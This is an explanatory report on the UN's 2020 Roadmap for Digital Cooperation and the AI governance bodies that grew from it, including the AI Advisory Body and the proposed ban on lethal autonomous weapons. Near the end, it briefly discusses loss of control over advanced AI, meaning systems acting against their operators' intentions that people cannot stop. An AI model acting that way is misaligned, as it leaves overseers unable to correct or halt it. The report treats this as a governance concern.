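# The UN Secretary-General's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation and its agenda for governing AI

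## What the Roadmap is, and its eight action areas

The Roadmap for Digital Cooperation is a report that UN Secretary-General António Guterres sent to the General Assembly in 2020. In UN usage, digital cooperation means working together on the social, ethical, legal and economic effects of digital technology, to increase its benefits and reduce its harms. The official text, the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), is document A/74/821, which has 20 pages and 96 numbered paragraphs. It is dated 29 May, and Guterres launched it on 11 June. A longer illustrated edition also circulates, so the paragraph numbers of A/74/821 are the safest way to cite the report.

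Every member state has a seat and a vote in the General Assembly. The Secretary-General heads the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, and reports to the Assembly. In a report like the Roadmap, Guterres could commit the Secretariat to do things and appeal to everyone else, but he could not bind a state or a company. His authority was limited even inside the UN, because specialised agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which deals with digital technologies, answer to their own governing bodies. Under paragraph 82, for example, the Secretariat would map programmes on digital inclusion, and other UN entities would join in "where possible".

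Guterres measured success by the Sustainable Development Goals, which member states adopted in 2015 as goals for 2030. He called digital cooperation a multi-stakeholder effort (paragraph 70), meaning that companies, civil society, academics and technical experts take part along with governments, though he kept governments "at the centre". The UN uses "multilateral", by contrast, for matters that governments decide among themselves.

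### From the High-level Panel to the Roadmap

The Roadmap answers an earlier report by outsiders. In July 2018 Guterres convened the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, with the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, as co-chairs. Its 20 members served in a personal capacity. They handed in their report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, on 10 June 2019, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Report of the UN Secretary-General’s High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, a notice inviting comments on it. (The Internet Governance Forum is the annual UN-convened meeting on internet policy, open to all stakeholders, which makes no binding decisions.)

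The members made five sets of recommendations, on an inclusive digital economy, on skills and institutions, on human rights, on trust and security, and on global cooperation. They acknowledged disagreements, and they offered three competing models for global digital governance without choosing between them.

ITU's *How we can foster digital cooperation in the ‘age of interdependence’* records that Guterres then appointed Fabrizio Hochschild, a UN official, to refine the recommendations with everyone concerned. The UN contacted member states and over 300 organisations. More than 100 sent comments, and some volunteered to lead further work (paragraph 3). Round tables of experts, each under "champions" chosen for experience and diversity, discussed the recommendations and supplied material for the Roadmap. Some of the bodies whose projects Guterres praised in the Roadmap had also led the groups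 advising him.

COVID-19 arrived while this was going on. The introduction opens with the pandemic, citing supercomputers screening drug compounds, lessons by video, false information on social media, and cyberattacks on hospitals and the World Health Organization (paragraphs 6–7). The pandemic mainly added urgency and examples, and had less influence on the Roadmap's promises. Guterres promised to speed up discussions on connectivity in emergencies (77) and urged the use of free digital tools against the disease (79), but most of the action points respond to recommendations that the High-level Panel had made before the pandemic.

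Guterres split the five sets of recommendations into eight areas:

| Area | Panel recommendation | Problem (paragraphs) | Action (paragraphs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global connectivity | 1A | 13–20 | 77 |
| Digital public goods | 1B | 21–25 | 78–80 |
| Digital inclusion | 1C, 1D | 26–32 | 81–82 |
| Digital capacity-building | 2 | 33–37 | 83–85 |
| Digital human rights | 3A, 3B | 38–52 | 86–87 |
| Artificial intelligence | 3C | 53–57 | 88–89 |
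| Digital trust and security | 4 | 58–65 | 90–92 |
| Global digital cooperation | 5A, 5B | 66–68 | 73–76, 93–94 |

Some problems raised in the introduction have no action point. Guterres noted there that information technology might come to use up to 20 per cent of the world's electricity (10), and that a US clearing-house had received 70 million pieces of child sexual abuse material in 2019 (11).

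### How firm the promises are

The Roadmap's promises vary considerably in strength, and their verbs are the best guide to how firm each one is. Jovan Kurbalija, who had co-led the High-level Panel's secretariat, sorted the promises by who was to act and ranked them from firm to weak in *Digital Roadmap*, a commentary on the newly launched text. He ranked "I will establish" highest, which Guterres used for a coalition on digital inclusion (81). Guterres used "I intend" for the Technology Envoy, a senior official who would advise UN leaders and be the first point of contact for outsiders (74), and for the advisory body on AI (88). Guterres also supported a list of reforms to the Internet Governance Forum and intended to carry them out "as appropriate" (94), which left him wide discretion.

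The wording changes again for work that fell to others. The UN human rights office "will develop" guidance on new technologies (86). Guterres had no authority over donors, legislatures or technology companies, so he wrote "I call upon" when asking donors to consider paying for data on inclusion (81), member states to put human rights at the centre of their digital laws, and technology leaders to publicly acknowledge the right to privacy and act on it (87). The weakest commitment is on a proposed statement on trust and security, where the Secretariat would keep exploring with member states "whether and how" to proceed (90).

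### Connectivity

About 93 per cent of the world's people lived within reach of mobile broadband or another internet service, by countries' own reports, but only 53.6 per cent used the internet, leaving some 3.6 billion offline (13). Most of those people already had coverage. Guterres pointed to cost, weak commercial incentives in poor markets and a lack of digital skills as obstacles. In 19 of the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest and most vulnerable states, 5 gigabytes of fixed broadband cost more than a fifth of monthly national income per head (15). In Myanmar, competition cut the price of a SIM card from $150 in 2013 to $1.50 in 2015.

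There was also no agreed baseline for the minimum connection a person needs or for what "affordable" means, and without one it would be hard to build a financing scheme (16–17). One proposed definition of affordability was a gigabyte of mobile data for no more than 2 per cent of average monthly income. Guterres set the goal of safe and affordable access for every person by 2030. The UN would support work on a baseline, bring investors together to look for new sources of finance, encourage rules that favour small providers, and promote Giga, a project of ITU and the UN children's fund UNICEF to connect every school in the world (77).

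The UN published two progress updates titled *Implementing the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, one in 2021 and one in 2022. The first reported that Giga had mapped over 800,000 schools and connected almost 3,000 in pilot projects. The second put the number of schools mapped at over a million and reported that more than 40 per cent of them had no connection. By then, ITU and the Technology Envoy's office had also agreed targets for 2030 with outside partners, and ITU's Partner2Connect coalition had gathered pledges of money or effort totalling over $25 billion, though that figure does not show how much anyone has since spent.

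Internet use is now well above the figure Guterres had. ITU (2026) estimated in November that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world, use the internet and 2 billion do not. Some 97 per cent live within reach of at least a 3G network, so the gap between coverage and use is 21 percentage points, down from about 39 in Guterres's figures. Use ranges from 93 per cent in high-income countries to 32 per cent in low-income ones. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data package is 6.1 per cent of income per head, three times the usual affordability target. The share of the world's people online rose by two points in the past year. At that pace it would reach about 84 per cent in 2030, well short of universal use.

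Little of this growth can safely be credited to the Roadmap. Internet use was rising before 2020, and the pandemic pushed schooling and work online. ITU's totals do not separate the Roadmap's effect from the effects of new networks and falling prices. Giga already existed when Guterres endorsed it. The clearest product of paragraph 77 is the set of 2030 targets. While ITU was still preparing the underlying framework, the United Nations described the targets as a direct response to the Roadmap. They help governments measure the problem but contribute only modestly to solving it.

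### Digital public goods, from recommendation to alliance

The idea of digital public goods passed through every stage of the process. Guterres used the term for open-source software, open data, open AI models, open standards and open content that respect privacy and other applicable laws and do no harm (78). A health ministry could adapt and run such software without paying for a licence.

Recommendation 1B of the High-level Panel asked for a broad alliance, including the UN, to create a platform for sharing digital public goods, pooling data sets and engaging talent in areas related to the Sustainable Development Goals. In paragraphs 21–25 of the Roadmap, Guterres wrote that the internet had begun as a publicly managed network with an open-source culture, but that the open share of it had since shrunk. Copyright and proprietary systems kept useful tools from the people who most needed them,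 and even a suitable open tool needed money and support before a country could use it at scale. As an example of the benefits of sharing, he cited the 2014–2015 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, where shared data had helped to contain the virus.

The action paragraphs are mild by comparison and include no promise of a new institution or money. Guterres urged governments, companies and the UN to promote open technology (78) and to use it to fight COVID-19 and advance the Goals (79). He welcomed the formation of the Digital Public Goods Alliance and asked it to keep working with similar initiatives (80).

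He hardly needed to, because the Alliance already existed. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPGA Strategy 2021 2026* dates its launch to December 2019, half a year before the Roadmap, and lists four founders: the governments of Norway and Sierra Leone, the Indian software think tank iSPIRT, and UNICEF. These were the four "champions" of recommendation 1B, and the group that was to advise on the recommendation had already carried it out. If any UN document led to the Alliance's creation, it was the High-level Panel's report.

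The Roadmap supplied a definition of digital public goods. The United Nations reported that by April 2021 the Digital Public Goods Alliance was developing a standard for checking candidates against that definition, and that people had submitted over 500 items for its database. The Alliance's *DPGA Welcomes Governance Board* (2022) describes how a governing board replaced the founders' interim group at the start of 2022. In its July 2022 update, the United Nations listed India, Uganda, Rwanda, Bangladesh and the US aid agency USAID as new members and mentioned funding commitments of several million.

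The Alliance has kept growing. Its *The 2025 State of the Digital Public Goods Ecosystem* (2026) lists over 220 verified goods and 50 members. The earlier figure of 500 was higher because it counted all submissions, including those that had not passed the Alliance's check. According to the *2024 DPG Ecosystem Report*, an AI system qualifies only if its training data are open, which excludes a model whose developer has released only the trained weights. In November 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026) announced Kenya as its newest member.

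### Inclusion, capacity-building and human rights

Some people within reach of a network still can't use it because of price, language, disability or custom. Under digital inclusion, Guterres put the gap between men's and women's internet use at 17 per cent worldwide in 2019 and 43 per cent in the least developed countries, and said it was growing (26). He promised to form an informal coalition of willing governments, companies and civil society groups, and backed yearly scorecards to track who was being left out (81). Resident coordinators, the officials who lead the UN's work in each country, would draw up action plans with their host governments (82).

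Capacity-building is the UN's term for giving people and institutions the skills to manage something themselves. The Roadmap cited a forecast of 230 million digital jobs in sub-Saharan Africa by 2030, which would require some 650 million training opportunities (33). Guterres complained that providers had based much of the existing training on what they could offer, with too little regard for what countries needed (34). He would therefore launch a network, with a facility run jointly by ITU and the UN Development Programme, to match requests for help with suitable providers (83–84).

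The promises that Guterres introduced with "I will" are the hardest to trace in the UN's own updates. In April 2021 the inclusion coalition, by then called the "network of networks", was still a concept, and UN Women was working with Mexico and Canada on a way to assess inclusion. The capacity-building network was still being designed. The United Nations update of July 2022 mentions neither network, but this is weak evidence that work had stopped, because the update covers only highlights. It does report that a survey of digital projects within the UN had drawn over 500 entries from more than 40 entities, and that UN teams in Ghana and Mongolia had received support on digital questions. By contrast, Guterres had said only that he "intended" to appoint a Technology Envoy, yet the Envoy's office opened in early 2021. He could make that appointment himself, whereas a coalition needed members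 and funding.

The gender gap has narrowed. ITU now finds 79 per cent of men and 74 per cent of women online, a gap of about 6 per cent relative to men's use. As with connectivity, it is difficult to say how much credit the Roadmap deserves.

On human rights, Guterres started from the principle that rights apply online as they do offline (38). He cited more than 7,000 data breaches in 2019, which exposed over 15 billion records (43). Over a billion people lacked recognised identification (46), and women and girls were reportedly 27 times more likely than men to suffer online harassment (51). He warned that facial recognition could misidentify members of minorities and lead to arbitrary arrests (49). He also noted that UN human rights bodies regard blanket internet shutdowns as a breach of international law (41). Kurbalija singled out the passage on how social media platforms make money as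 new for a UN policy document. Platforms have an incentive to collect personal data because they earn money from advertising, and Guterres wrote that changes to this model would have to be considered (45).

The action the Roadmap promised was narrower than the problems it described. The UN human rights office would write guidance for the whole UN system on human rights due diligence, which means checking a technology for possible harm to people's rights before and while using it (86). For everything else, the Roadmap appealed to states and companies. In early 2021 Guterres opened an online collection of existing UN guidance on digital rights. The new guidance was still in preparation in July 2022.

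On AI, Guterres found over 160 sets of principles but no common platform to connect them, and said he intended to set up an advisory body. On global digital cooperation, he described the existing arrangements as too complex and hard for poorer countries to enter, and proposed strengthening the Internet Governance Forum.

### The statement on trust and security

One email provider reported over 18 million malicious emails a day related to COVID-19 during a single week in April 2020 (59). Close to half of all countries had no computer emergency response team to deal with cyberattacks (62). In response, Guterres proposed a broad declaration on digital trust and security that all member states would endorse, and that companies and civil society could then sign up to (90–92).

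Two UN groups of states were already discussing how international law and norms of good conduct apply in cyberspace, so the Secretary-General said that the proposed statement would not duplicate their technical work (91). He presented it as a development issue, on the grounds that people will not gain much from digital services they cannot trust. Kurbalija thought this angle was underrated, but noted the "many caveats" around the proposal and the lack of any other action point on security.

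In April 2021 the Secretariat was still exploring the idea with member states. The United Nations' update that month cited a letter of support from over 70 civil society organisations and prominent individuals, but dated it to September 2021, evidently by mistake. By July 2022 the United Nations' account no longer mentioned the proposal. It quoted instead from the declaration that member states had adopted in September 2020 for the organisation's 75th anniversary, in which they agreed that digital trust and security "must continue to be a priority". The Secretariat cannot have regarded this one clause in a general text as the statement Guterres wanted, since it was still asking governments in April 2021 whether they would like one.

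## What the Roadmap said about AI, and the advisory body it proposed

The Roadmap's passages on AI respond to recommendation 3C of the High-level Panel, which the Roadmap reproduces in a footnote. The Panel's members wanted AI systems designed so that people can explain the systems' decisions and humans are accountable for their use. They recommended audits and certification schemes to check the systems against engineering and ethical standards, which governments would develop with companies, experts and civil society. They said that nobody should delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. They also wanted more cooperation on how to apply principles such as transparency and freedom from bias in different social settings.

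Guterres called these "important areas on which to engage" (paragraph 55) but left most of them out of his action points. The two action paragraphs on AI (88–89) don't mention explainable decisions or human accountability. The closest they come to audits and certification is a suggestion that an advisory body could "exchange views" on standards and compliance. Guterres could not force companies to accept audits, but he could have called on states to require them, as he called on states to protect human rights in their digital laws. His one promise on AI was the advisory body, though he also urged everyone to promote open AI models as digital public goods (paragraph 78).

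### The ban on autonomous weapons

Guterres took his strongest position on life-and-death decisions. He noted that the recommendation matched his own call for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. The ban is also missing from the action points. States were already discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately (55). Its parties decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a ban.

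In July 2023 the United Nations reported that Guterres would call for states to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit lethal weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot be used lawfully in war. By September 2024, 120 member states supported a new treaty, according to *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the United Nations AI Advisory Body that eventually grew out of the Roadmap. The body urged states to meet the 2026 deadline and to draw a red line against relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously.

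The year Guterres named is almost over. The convention's parties had asked a group of government experts to work out elements of an instrument in time for a review conference in 2026, leaving open whether the instrument would be binding. The 120 supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did with anti-personnel landmines, but it would not bind the powers that did not join.

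### The gaps Guterres found

AI was already used for tasks ranging from navigation to genome sequencing, and Guterres cited a forecast that it would add nearly $4 trillion to global markets by 2022 (53). Recommendation 3C had drawn hundreds of responses. He nevertheless found a gap in international governance, which he divided into problems of representation, coordination and expertise (56).

Developing countries were largely absent from the most prominent forums on AI. A footnote in the Roadmap lists some of the main initiatives: the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, led mainly by like-minded states; a policy observatory run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries; a programme of the engineers' association IEEE; and the Partnership on AI, which links companies with civil society. An advisory body could fairly easily include people from the missing countries, but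 it could not open these other forums to them, and the gap there persisted. The 2024 UN report examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, including 48 of the 54 in the African group, were party to none of them, while seven countries, all rich, were party to all of them.

An advisory body could help with coordination by comparing the 160 or more existing sets of AI principles and pointing out conflicts. But it could not oblige a company or government to adopt anyone else's version, and it would add to the number of forums. The number of documents may also not have been the main problem. The Advisory Body's members later complained that compliance with AI principles often depended on goodwill, which would still be true if all 160 sets were merged into one.

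An advisory body was least suited to fixing the shortage of expertise in public administrations. Officials who have to buy or regulate AI systems need training and colleagues who understand the technology, and both cost money. Guterres cited AI for Good, the yearly summit convened by ITU, as an attempt to help, but thought opportunities were still being missed without a more systematic effort. Good advice might show governments which skills they lack, but the Advisory Body itself concluded in 2024 that supplying those skills would take a separate network and a fund.

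### What "trustworthy" AI means in the Roadmap

The advisory body was to give guidance on AI that is "trustworthy, human-rights based, safe and sustainable and promotes peace" (88). Guterres defined none of these terms, but the harms he named elsewhere in the text give some idea of what he meant.

"Human-rights based" is the clearest term, because human rights treaties already exist. Guterres warned that facial recognition and related systems could misidentify people's gender or contribute to the refusal of a loan (49), and wrote that AI must not erode rights, deepen inequality or worsen discrimination (57). "Promotes peace" most plausibly refers to autonomous weapons. "Safe" is harder to define. Guterres wrote that AI can compromise users' "safety and agency", and gave as examples autonomous weapons and deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video or sound (54). A deepfake can work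 as its maker intended, so safety here has to include protection from deliberate misuse as well as from malfunction. "Sustainable" more likely means useful for development than environmentally friendly, because Guterres referred to the Sustainable Development Goals when he discussed AI. He tied no particular harm to "trustworthy". Its best definition comes from recommendation 3C, by which a system deserves trust if someone can explain its decisions and a human is accountable for them.

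The OECD's 2019 AI principles, for example, had already described trustworthy AI more fully, under five headings: benefit to people and the planet, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. They say that people harmed by an AI system's output should be able to challenge it, and that a system should work properly under foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. Developers can test a system against these requirements more easily than against the word "safe". Guterres may have had a diplomatic reason not to borrow the list, since most UN member states do not belong to the OECD.

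UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, was working on its own text when the Roadmap appeared, and Guterres praised that work as an example of inclusiveness (56). The resulting Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence followed in 2021, and all UNESCO's member states signed up to it. *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*, a United Nations University paper, notes that people have hailed it as the first global effort to set norms for AI. The Recommendation covers much of what the Roadmap leaves open. It calls for human oversight, limits the use of AI to what a legitimate aim requires, and opposes its use for social scoring and mass surveillance. It also repeats the High-level Panel's position that humans should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI. Like the OECD principles, it is not legally binding, but a government can check its own laws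 against it, which would be very difficult with only the Roadmap's phrase to go on.

The Roadmap does not discuss loss of control over advanced AI, meaning systems that act against their operators' intentions and that people cannot reliably stop. Its warning about autonomous weapons concerns humans choosing to hand over a decision to a machine. The omission was normal for a UN document of the time. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, only the day before the date on the Roadmap. Still, some of Guterres's advisers already knew of the concern. One of the groups behind the proposal was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had campaigned on the risks of advanced AI for years.

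### From proposal to Advisory Body

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Global AI governance at the UN*, the UN invited the institute to help lead the Roadmap's work on AI. The institute recommended the advisory body together with Finland, France, UNESCO, the UN innovation unit Global Pulse and the office of Fabrizio Hochschild. They gave the body three aims: to build capacity for developing and using AI, to make global discussions more representative, and to use AI for the Sustainable Development Goals. The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, a one-page summary of the proposal, lists the same aims almost word for word. Coordination, which Guterres listed as its own gap, is not one of these aims, although the summary separately proposes a platform to lead and facilitate work on AI.

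Consultations began in 2020. Danit Gal, the UN adviser who led the AI work, wrote in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* that states, companies, universities, civil society groups and UN agencies were taking part, and invited readers to join. She blamed the exclusion of poorer countries partly on "closed-door conversations". The United Nations reported in April 2021 that consultations were continuing, with an online platform for comments, and that it had released a guide to existing AI strategies. Its July 2022 update does not mention the proposal. Guterres convened the body in October 2023, more than three years after announcing it.

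Neither update explains the delay. One likely factor is that the post of Technology Envoy was vacant for much of the time until Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill in 2022. The envoy's office was in charge of the proposal, according to an undated description published by ITU. Even after Gill arrived, the body was not set up immediately.

AI changed in the meantime. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in July 2023 Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, said that generative AI had left him "shocked and impressed". The research institute IISD reported that in the same speech he announced the advisory body as a first step and welcomed calls for a new UN entity on AI. At the launch in October, recorded in *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*, he again began with the past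 year's advances, and described watching himself deliver a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he does not speak. The United Nations' call for nominations, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, credits the Roadmap as the source of the idea, but the urgency seems to have come from generative AI.

By then the plan had changed too:

| | Roadmap's plan (2020) | AI Advisory Body (2023) |
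|---|---|---|
| Members | States, UN entities, companies, universities and civil society groups | 39 individuals from 33 countries, in a personal capacity |
| Selection | Not specified | By Guterres, from states' nominations and a public call |
| Duration | Not specified | One year, which he could extend |
| Main task | Guidance on AI for Guterres and the international community | Two reports on how to govern AI internationally |
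| Further tasks | Share good practice, exchange views on standards and compliance, publicise UN work | Consult widely; if it chose, make detailed recommendations on a new AI agency |

The United Nations had planned for up to 32 experts, according to an earlier notice, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. The final number was 39, chosen from over 2,000 nominations, according to the UN's *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The co-chairs were James Manyika of Google and Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for AI. Other members included Mira Murati, at the time OpenAI's chief technology officer, the Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

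The switch from institutions to individuals mattered more than the number of members. Under the 2020 plan, governments and companies would have sat in the same body and exchanged views with no fixed end date. Individuals could write a report within a year without having a government or company approve each sentence, but they could not commit a government to anything. The members described their final report as a majority consensus, which no one had to endorse in every detail.

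### What the Advisory Body recommended

The members published an interim report in December 2023 and the final one in September 2024. In between, they held 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects with more than 500 participants and received over 250 written submissions. The final report makes seven recommendations, most of which split the work Guterres had planned for one advisory body among several new institutions.

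To improve representation and shared knowledge, the members proposed an independent scientific panel and twice-yearly meetings of all states. The panel would publish a yearly assessment of AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and special reports on new dangers. At the meetings, states would compare their policies and voluntarily report serious AI incidents, with companies and civil society contributing. These proposals later became the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

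To improve coordination, the members wanted an exchange where standards bodies would keep a register of definitions and look for gaps. The main international bodies had adopted 117 AI standards by June 2024, but terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" still had no agreed definitions. The Roadmap's undefined phrase was another example of this problem. The members also recommended a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, to support the other new institutions and get the UN's agencies to take a common position.

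The remaining recommendations were for a network of training centres, a global fund, and a framework for the data used to train AI. According to the report, developing countries hosted none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large models, although the members acknowledged that their list was only a rough proxy. The members did not promise poorer countries access to the most advanced computing, which even rich states struggle to obtain. The fund would help provide shared computing, data sets and testing tools to countries that could not otherwise get them. The data framework would set common definitions and model contracts without creating new legal rights over data.

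### Why it did not propose an AI agency

The members declined to recommend an international AI agency, although their terms of reference had invited them to set out its functions, form and timetable, and Guterres had spoken favourably of the idea. They thought that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that member states had little desire for an expensive new organisation (paragraph 181 of their report). Gill, the envoy, had already expressed a similar view in Fox News' *UN tech chief discusses AI advisory group, possible watchdog agency*, calling the need urgent but suggesting that states would first have to agree on general policies.

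The members thought the International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters of an AI agency often cite, was a weak comparison. It helps states use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and inspects them to check that they are not building weapons. Nuclear programmes depend on specific materials and on facilities that states mostly control, and nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to hide. AI is much more widely spread and largely in private hands, and the members expected AI weapons to be neither costly nor easy to detect. They saw more promise in some financial bodies, which get countries to follow common rules without a treaty by using peer review and damaging the reputation of those that refuse.

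The members thought, however, that states might reconsider creating an agency if they faced the prospect of AI that no one could control or contain, systems that no one could trace back to a person, company or state, or signs of "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the AI of 2024. This brought loss of control, which was absent from the Roadmap, into the UN's discussion of AI. The members recognised that, given the speed of AI, waiting for a threat to appear might mean responding too late (206). They therefore wanted experts to watch for threats through the scientific panel and the policy dialogue. That is a reasonable way to get a warning, but the report names no measurable threshold. Member states would also have to decide whether to act on a warning, and they might take years to negotiate an agency from scratch.

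Their survey of experts helps explain why they gave only modest attention to loss of control. In May 2024, 348 AI experts from 68 countries rated how worried they were about various harms over the following 18 months. Some 78 per cent were concerned or very concerned about damage to reliable information, and 75 per cent about states' use of AI in armed conflict. Fewer than half were as concerned about unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, a category that included loss of human control. The short horizon probably led respondents to worry more about harms that were already visible.

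### Critics and replies

Some of the strongest opposition came from people who thought the UN was claiming too large a role. Devex, a news site on international development, reported that the Biden administration was resisting the UN's ambitions on AI. It also described a "turf war" between Gill, who wanted a central role for the UN, and agencies such as ITU, which had their own AI programmes. Fiona Alexander, a former US Department of Commerce official, published a commentary under a headline about a UN "AI power grab". The Advisory Body's seven proposals were much milder than that headline suggests. None would give the UN authority over a company or a national regulator, and the proposed office would draw on existing UN staff where it could. The agencies' complaint is stronger, because even a small central office that speaks for the whole UN on AI would take some influence from them.

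Another objection is that the world already has too many forums on AI. *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), by Global Partners Digital, a digital rights organisation that had followed the work closely, welcomed the Advisory Body as a possible opening for the UN to lead coordination in a "fractured" field. The body's members similarly argued that the UN could connect existing efforts and should sometimes step aside for them. Cheney (2026), in *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*, reported in February that Gill acknowledged the field was still fragmented, with dozens of global forums discussing AI at once. Guterres had made much the same complaint in 2020. The new UN institutions have added to the number of forums, but they were only just starting work, so it is too early to say that they have failed to reduce it.

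The membership is also open to criticism because Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all had senior staff on a body advising on how to govern their industry, and one of the co-chairs came from Google. The UN's defence is that members served as individuals alongside academics, officials and campaigners, and that leaving out the companies would have left the group without people who had first-hand knowledge of the most advanced systems. However, serving in a personal capacity does not remove a conflict of interest. The report includes statements the companies are unlikely to have welcomed, such as that nothing can justify the concentration of decision-making in the AI industry, but its recommendations would not have placed a binding duty on any of them.

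## The Technology Envoy and the reform of global digital governance

In 2020 a government that wanted a say in digital policy had to follow ITU on networks, UNESCO on the ethics of AI, two UN groups on cyberspace, the Internet Governance Forum and many bodies outside the UN. In paragraph 67 of the Roadmap, Guterres described this system as complex, diffuse and not necessarily effective. The lack of a common entry point was hardest on developing countries, smaller companies and marginalised groups, because they lacked the money and expertise to work out which meetings mattered and attend them. He proposed strengthening the Internet Governance Forum and appointing a Technology Envoy whom anyone could approach first.

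### The three models

The High-level Panel had described three ways to organise digital governance. EuroDIG, a European internet policy forum, reproduces the Panel's text on its comment site under the title *Three possible architectures for global digital cooperation*. All three architectures concern norms, which are shared rules of conduct that are not necessarily law.

| Model | Who drafts norms | Who adopts them | What the UN does |
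|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Governance Forum Plus ("IGF Plus") | Groups of interested parties, convened by a "Policy Incubator" | Governments and other existing decision-making bodies | Hosts the Forum and its secretariat; the Secretary-General appoints its advisory group |
| Distributed co-governance | Self-governing networks, each working on one issue | Anyone who chooses to; governments can turn norms into law | Can support networks and help to coordinate them loosely, without controlling them |
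| Digital commons | Working groups, with a lead organisation for each subject | Governments and others, in whichever forum has the authority | Runs a small secretariat and services an annual meeting |

The Forum dates from the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which ended in Tunis in 2005. By 2019 too few officials and companies were taking part, especially from small and developing countries, and the discussions seldom led to action. Under IGF Plus, someone who saw a gap in regulation could ask the Policy Incubator to examine it. The Incubator would first check whether existing rules covered the problem. If they did not, it would bring together interested governments, companies and civil society groups to draft a proposal, and later follow up with the bodies that adopted it. A separate help desk would direct governments to advice on matters such as drafting a law.

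Distributed co-governance is modelled on the way engineers set internet standards. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, volunteers write technical standards, and companies adopt them because their products have to work together. The High-level Panel's members wanted similar networks for wider economic and social questions. Each network would form around one issue, publish its norms on a shared exchange and work for a limited time. It could move quickly because it would not have to negotiate a treaty. However, the members warned that the experts in existing technical bodies are rather similar to one another, and that the new networks would need a broader mix.

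The digital commons model borrows from agreements on the sea and outer space, which treat some areas as shared by everyone. Its working groups would learn from practical projects. A group applying AI to a health problem, for example, would have to work out how to pool data and protect privacy, and could then report its solutions to the annual meeting for others to reuse.

None of these models would have given the new bodies the power to make binding rules. They differed mainly in where the drafting would happen, and all depended on governments or companies choosing to use the drafts. Persuading governments to take the drafts seriously therefore mattered more than the choice of model.

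### Why the Forum won, and how it has changed

Guterres saw momentum behind IGF Plus, although some of those consulted wanted to keep studying the other two models or combine features of all three (68). Member states were considering a trial of distributed co-governance at national or regional level. The Internet Governance Forum already had a UN mandate, established procedures and a network of 114 national, regional and youth forums, whereas the alternatives required new institutions. IGF Plus also had well-organised supporters, and the Forum's participants had an interest in strengthening it. The Forum focused its own 2019 consultation on IGF Plus and planned a main session on the High-level Panel's proposals at that year's annual meeting.

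Paragraph 93 lists seven reforms to the Forum. The most important was a high-level body, drawn from all kinds of stakeholders, that would address urgent issues and pass the Forum's proposals on to decision-makers. The others were a narrower agenda, sessions for ministers or members of parliament, closer ties with the national and regional forums, better use of work between annual meetings, secure funding, and more publicity. Guterres kept the channel for carrying proposals to governments but left out the Policy Incubator, which was supposed to draft them, so the Forum could become better run and better connected without producing many more norms.

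According to the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology's *Implementation of Outcomes of the World Summit on the Information Society* (2022), Guterres established the high-level body as the Forum's Leadership Panel, which the UN announced in August 2022. It has fifteen members, and the envoy sits on it by virtue of office. The panel can bring an issue to a government's attention, but the government does not have to respond.

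The Forum's legal position changed more in December 2025, when the General Assembly made the Forum permanent in its twenty-year review of the results of the World Summit, as CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports. Until then the Forum had run on temporary mandates, most recently a ten-year mandate from 2015. Afnic, which manages France's .fr internet addresses, describes objections to several dozen paragraphs of the text and then to a compromise draft, until the Assembly's president stepped in. Member states adopted the text by consensus on 17 December, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*.

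Permanent status lets the Forum's staff plan beyond the next renewal, but its meetings still make no binding decisions. The Roadmap was only partly responsible for this change. Guterres had asked for the Forum's long-term sustainability, but the Assembly had scheduled the review in 2015, as the Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* notes, and states would have had to decide the Forum's future at that review even without the Roadmap.

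### What the envoy could and could not do

Guterres wrote in paragraph 74 of the Roadmap that the Technology Envoy would advise the UN's senior leaders on technology trends, advocate for digital cooperation, and be the "first port of call" for governments, companies and civil society. The High-level Panel's members had already noted that Guterres might appoint an envoy, and he told the Internet Governance Forum in 2019 that he would do so soon, according to *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy*, an article in PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN.

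None of the three tasks gave the envoy authority over UN agencies. The envoy could convene agencies and ask them for information, but could not, for example, tell ITU to drop a programme because UNESCO had a similar one. In its 2022 account, the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology called its role informal and put "coordinating" in quotation marks.

The envoy also lacked regular funding. PassBlue reported that the money came mainly from European countries and foundations, and that the first budget ran only from February to December 2021. Its sources said that the preferred candidate for the post would either bring funding or win enough support in the General Assembly for member states to pay. If the candidate brought funding from a government, that government could expect influence over the envoy's work.

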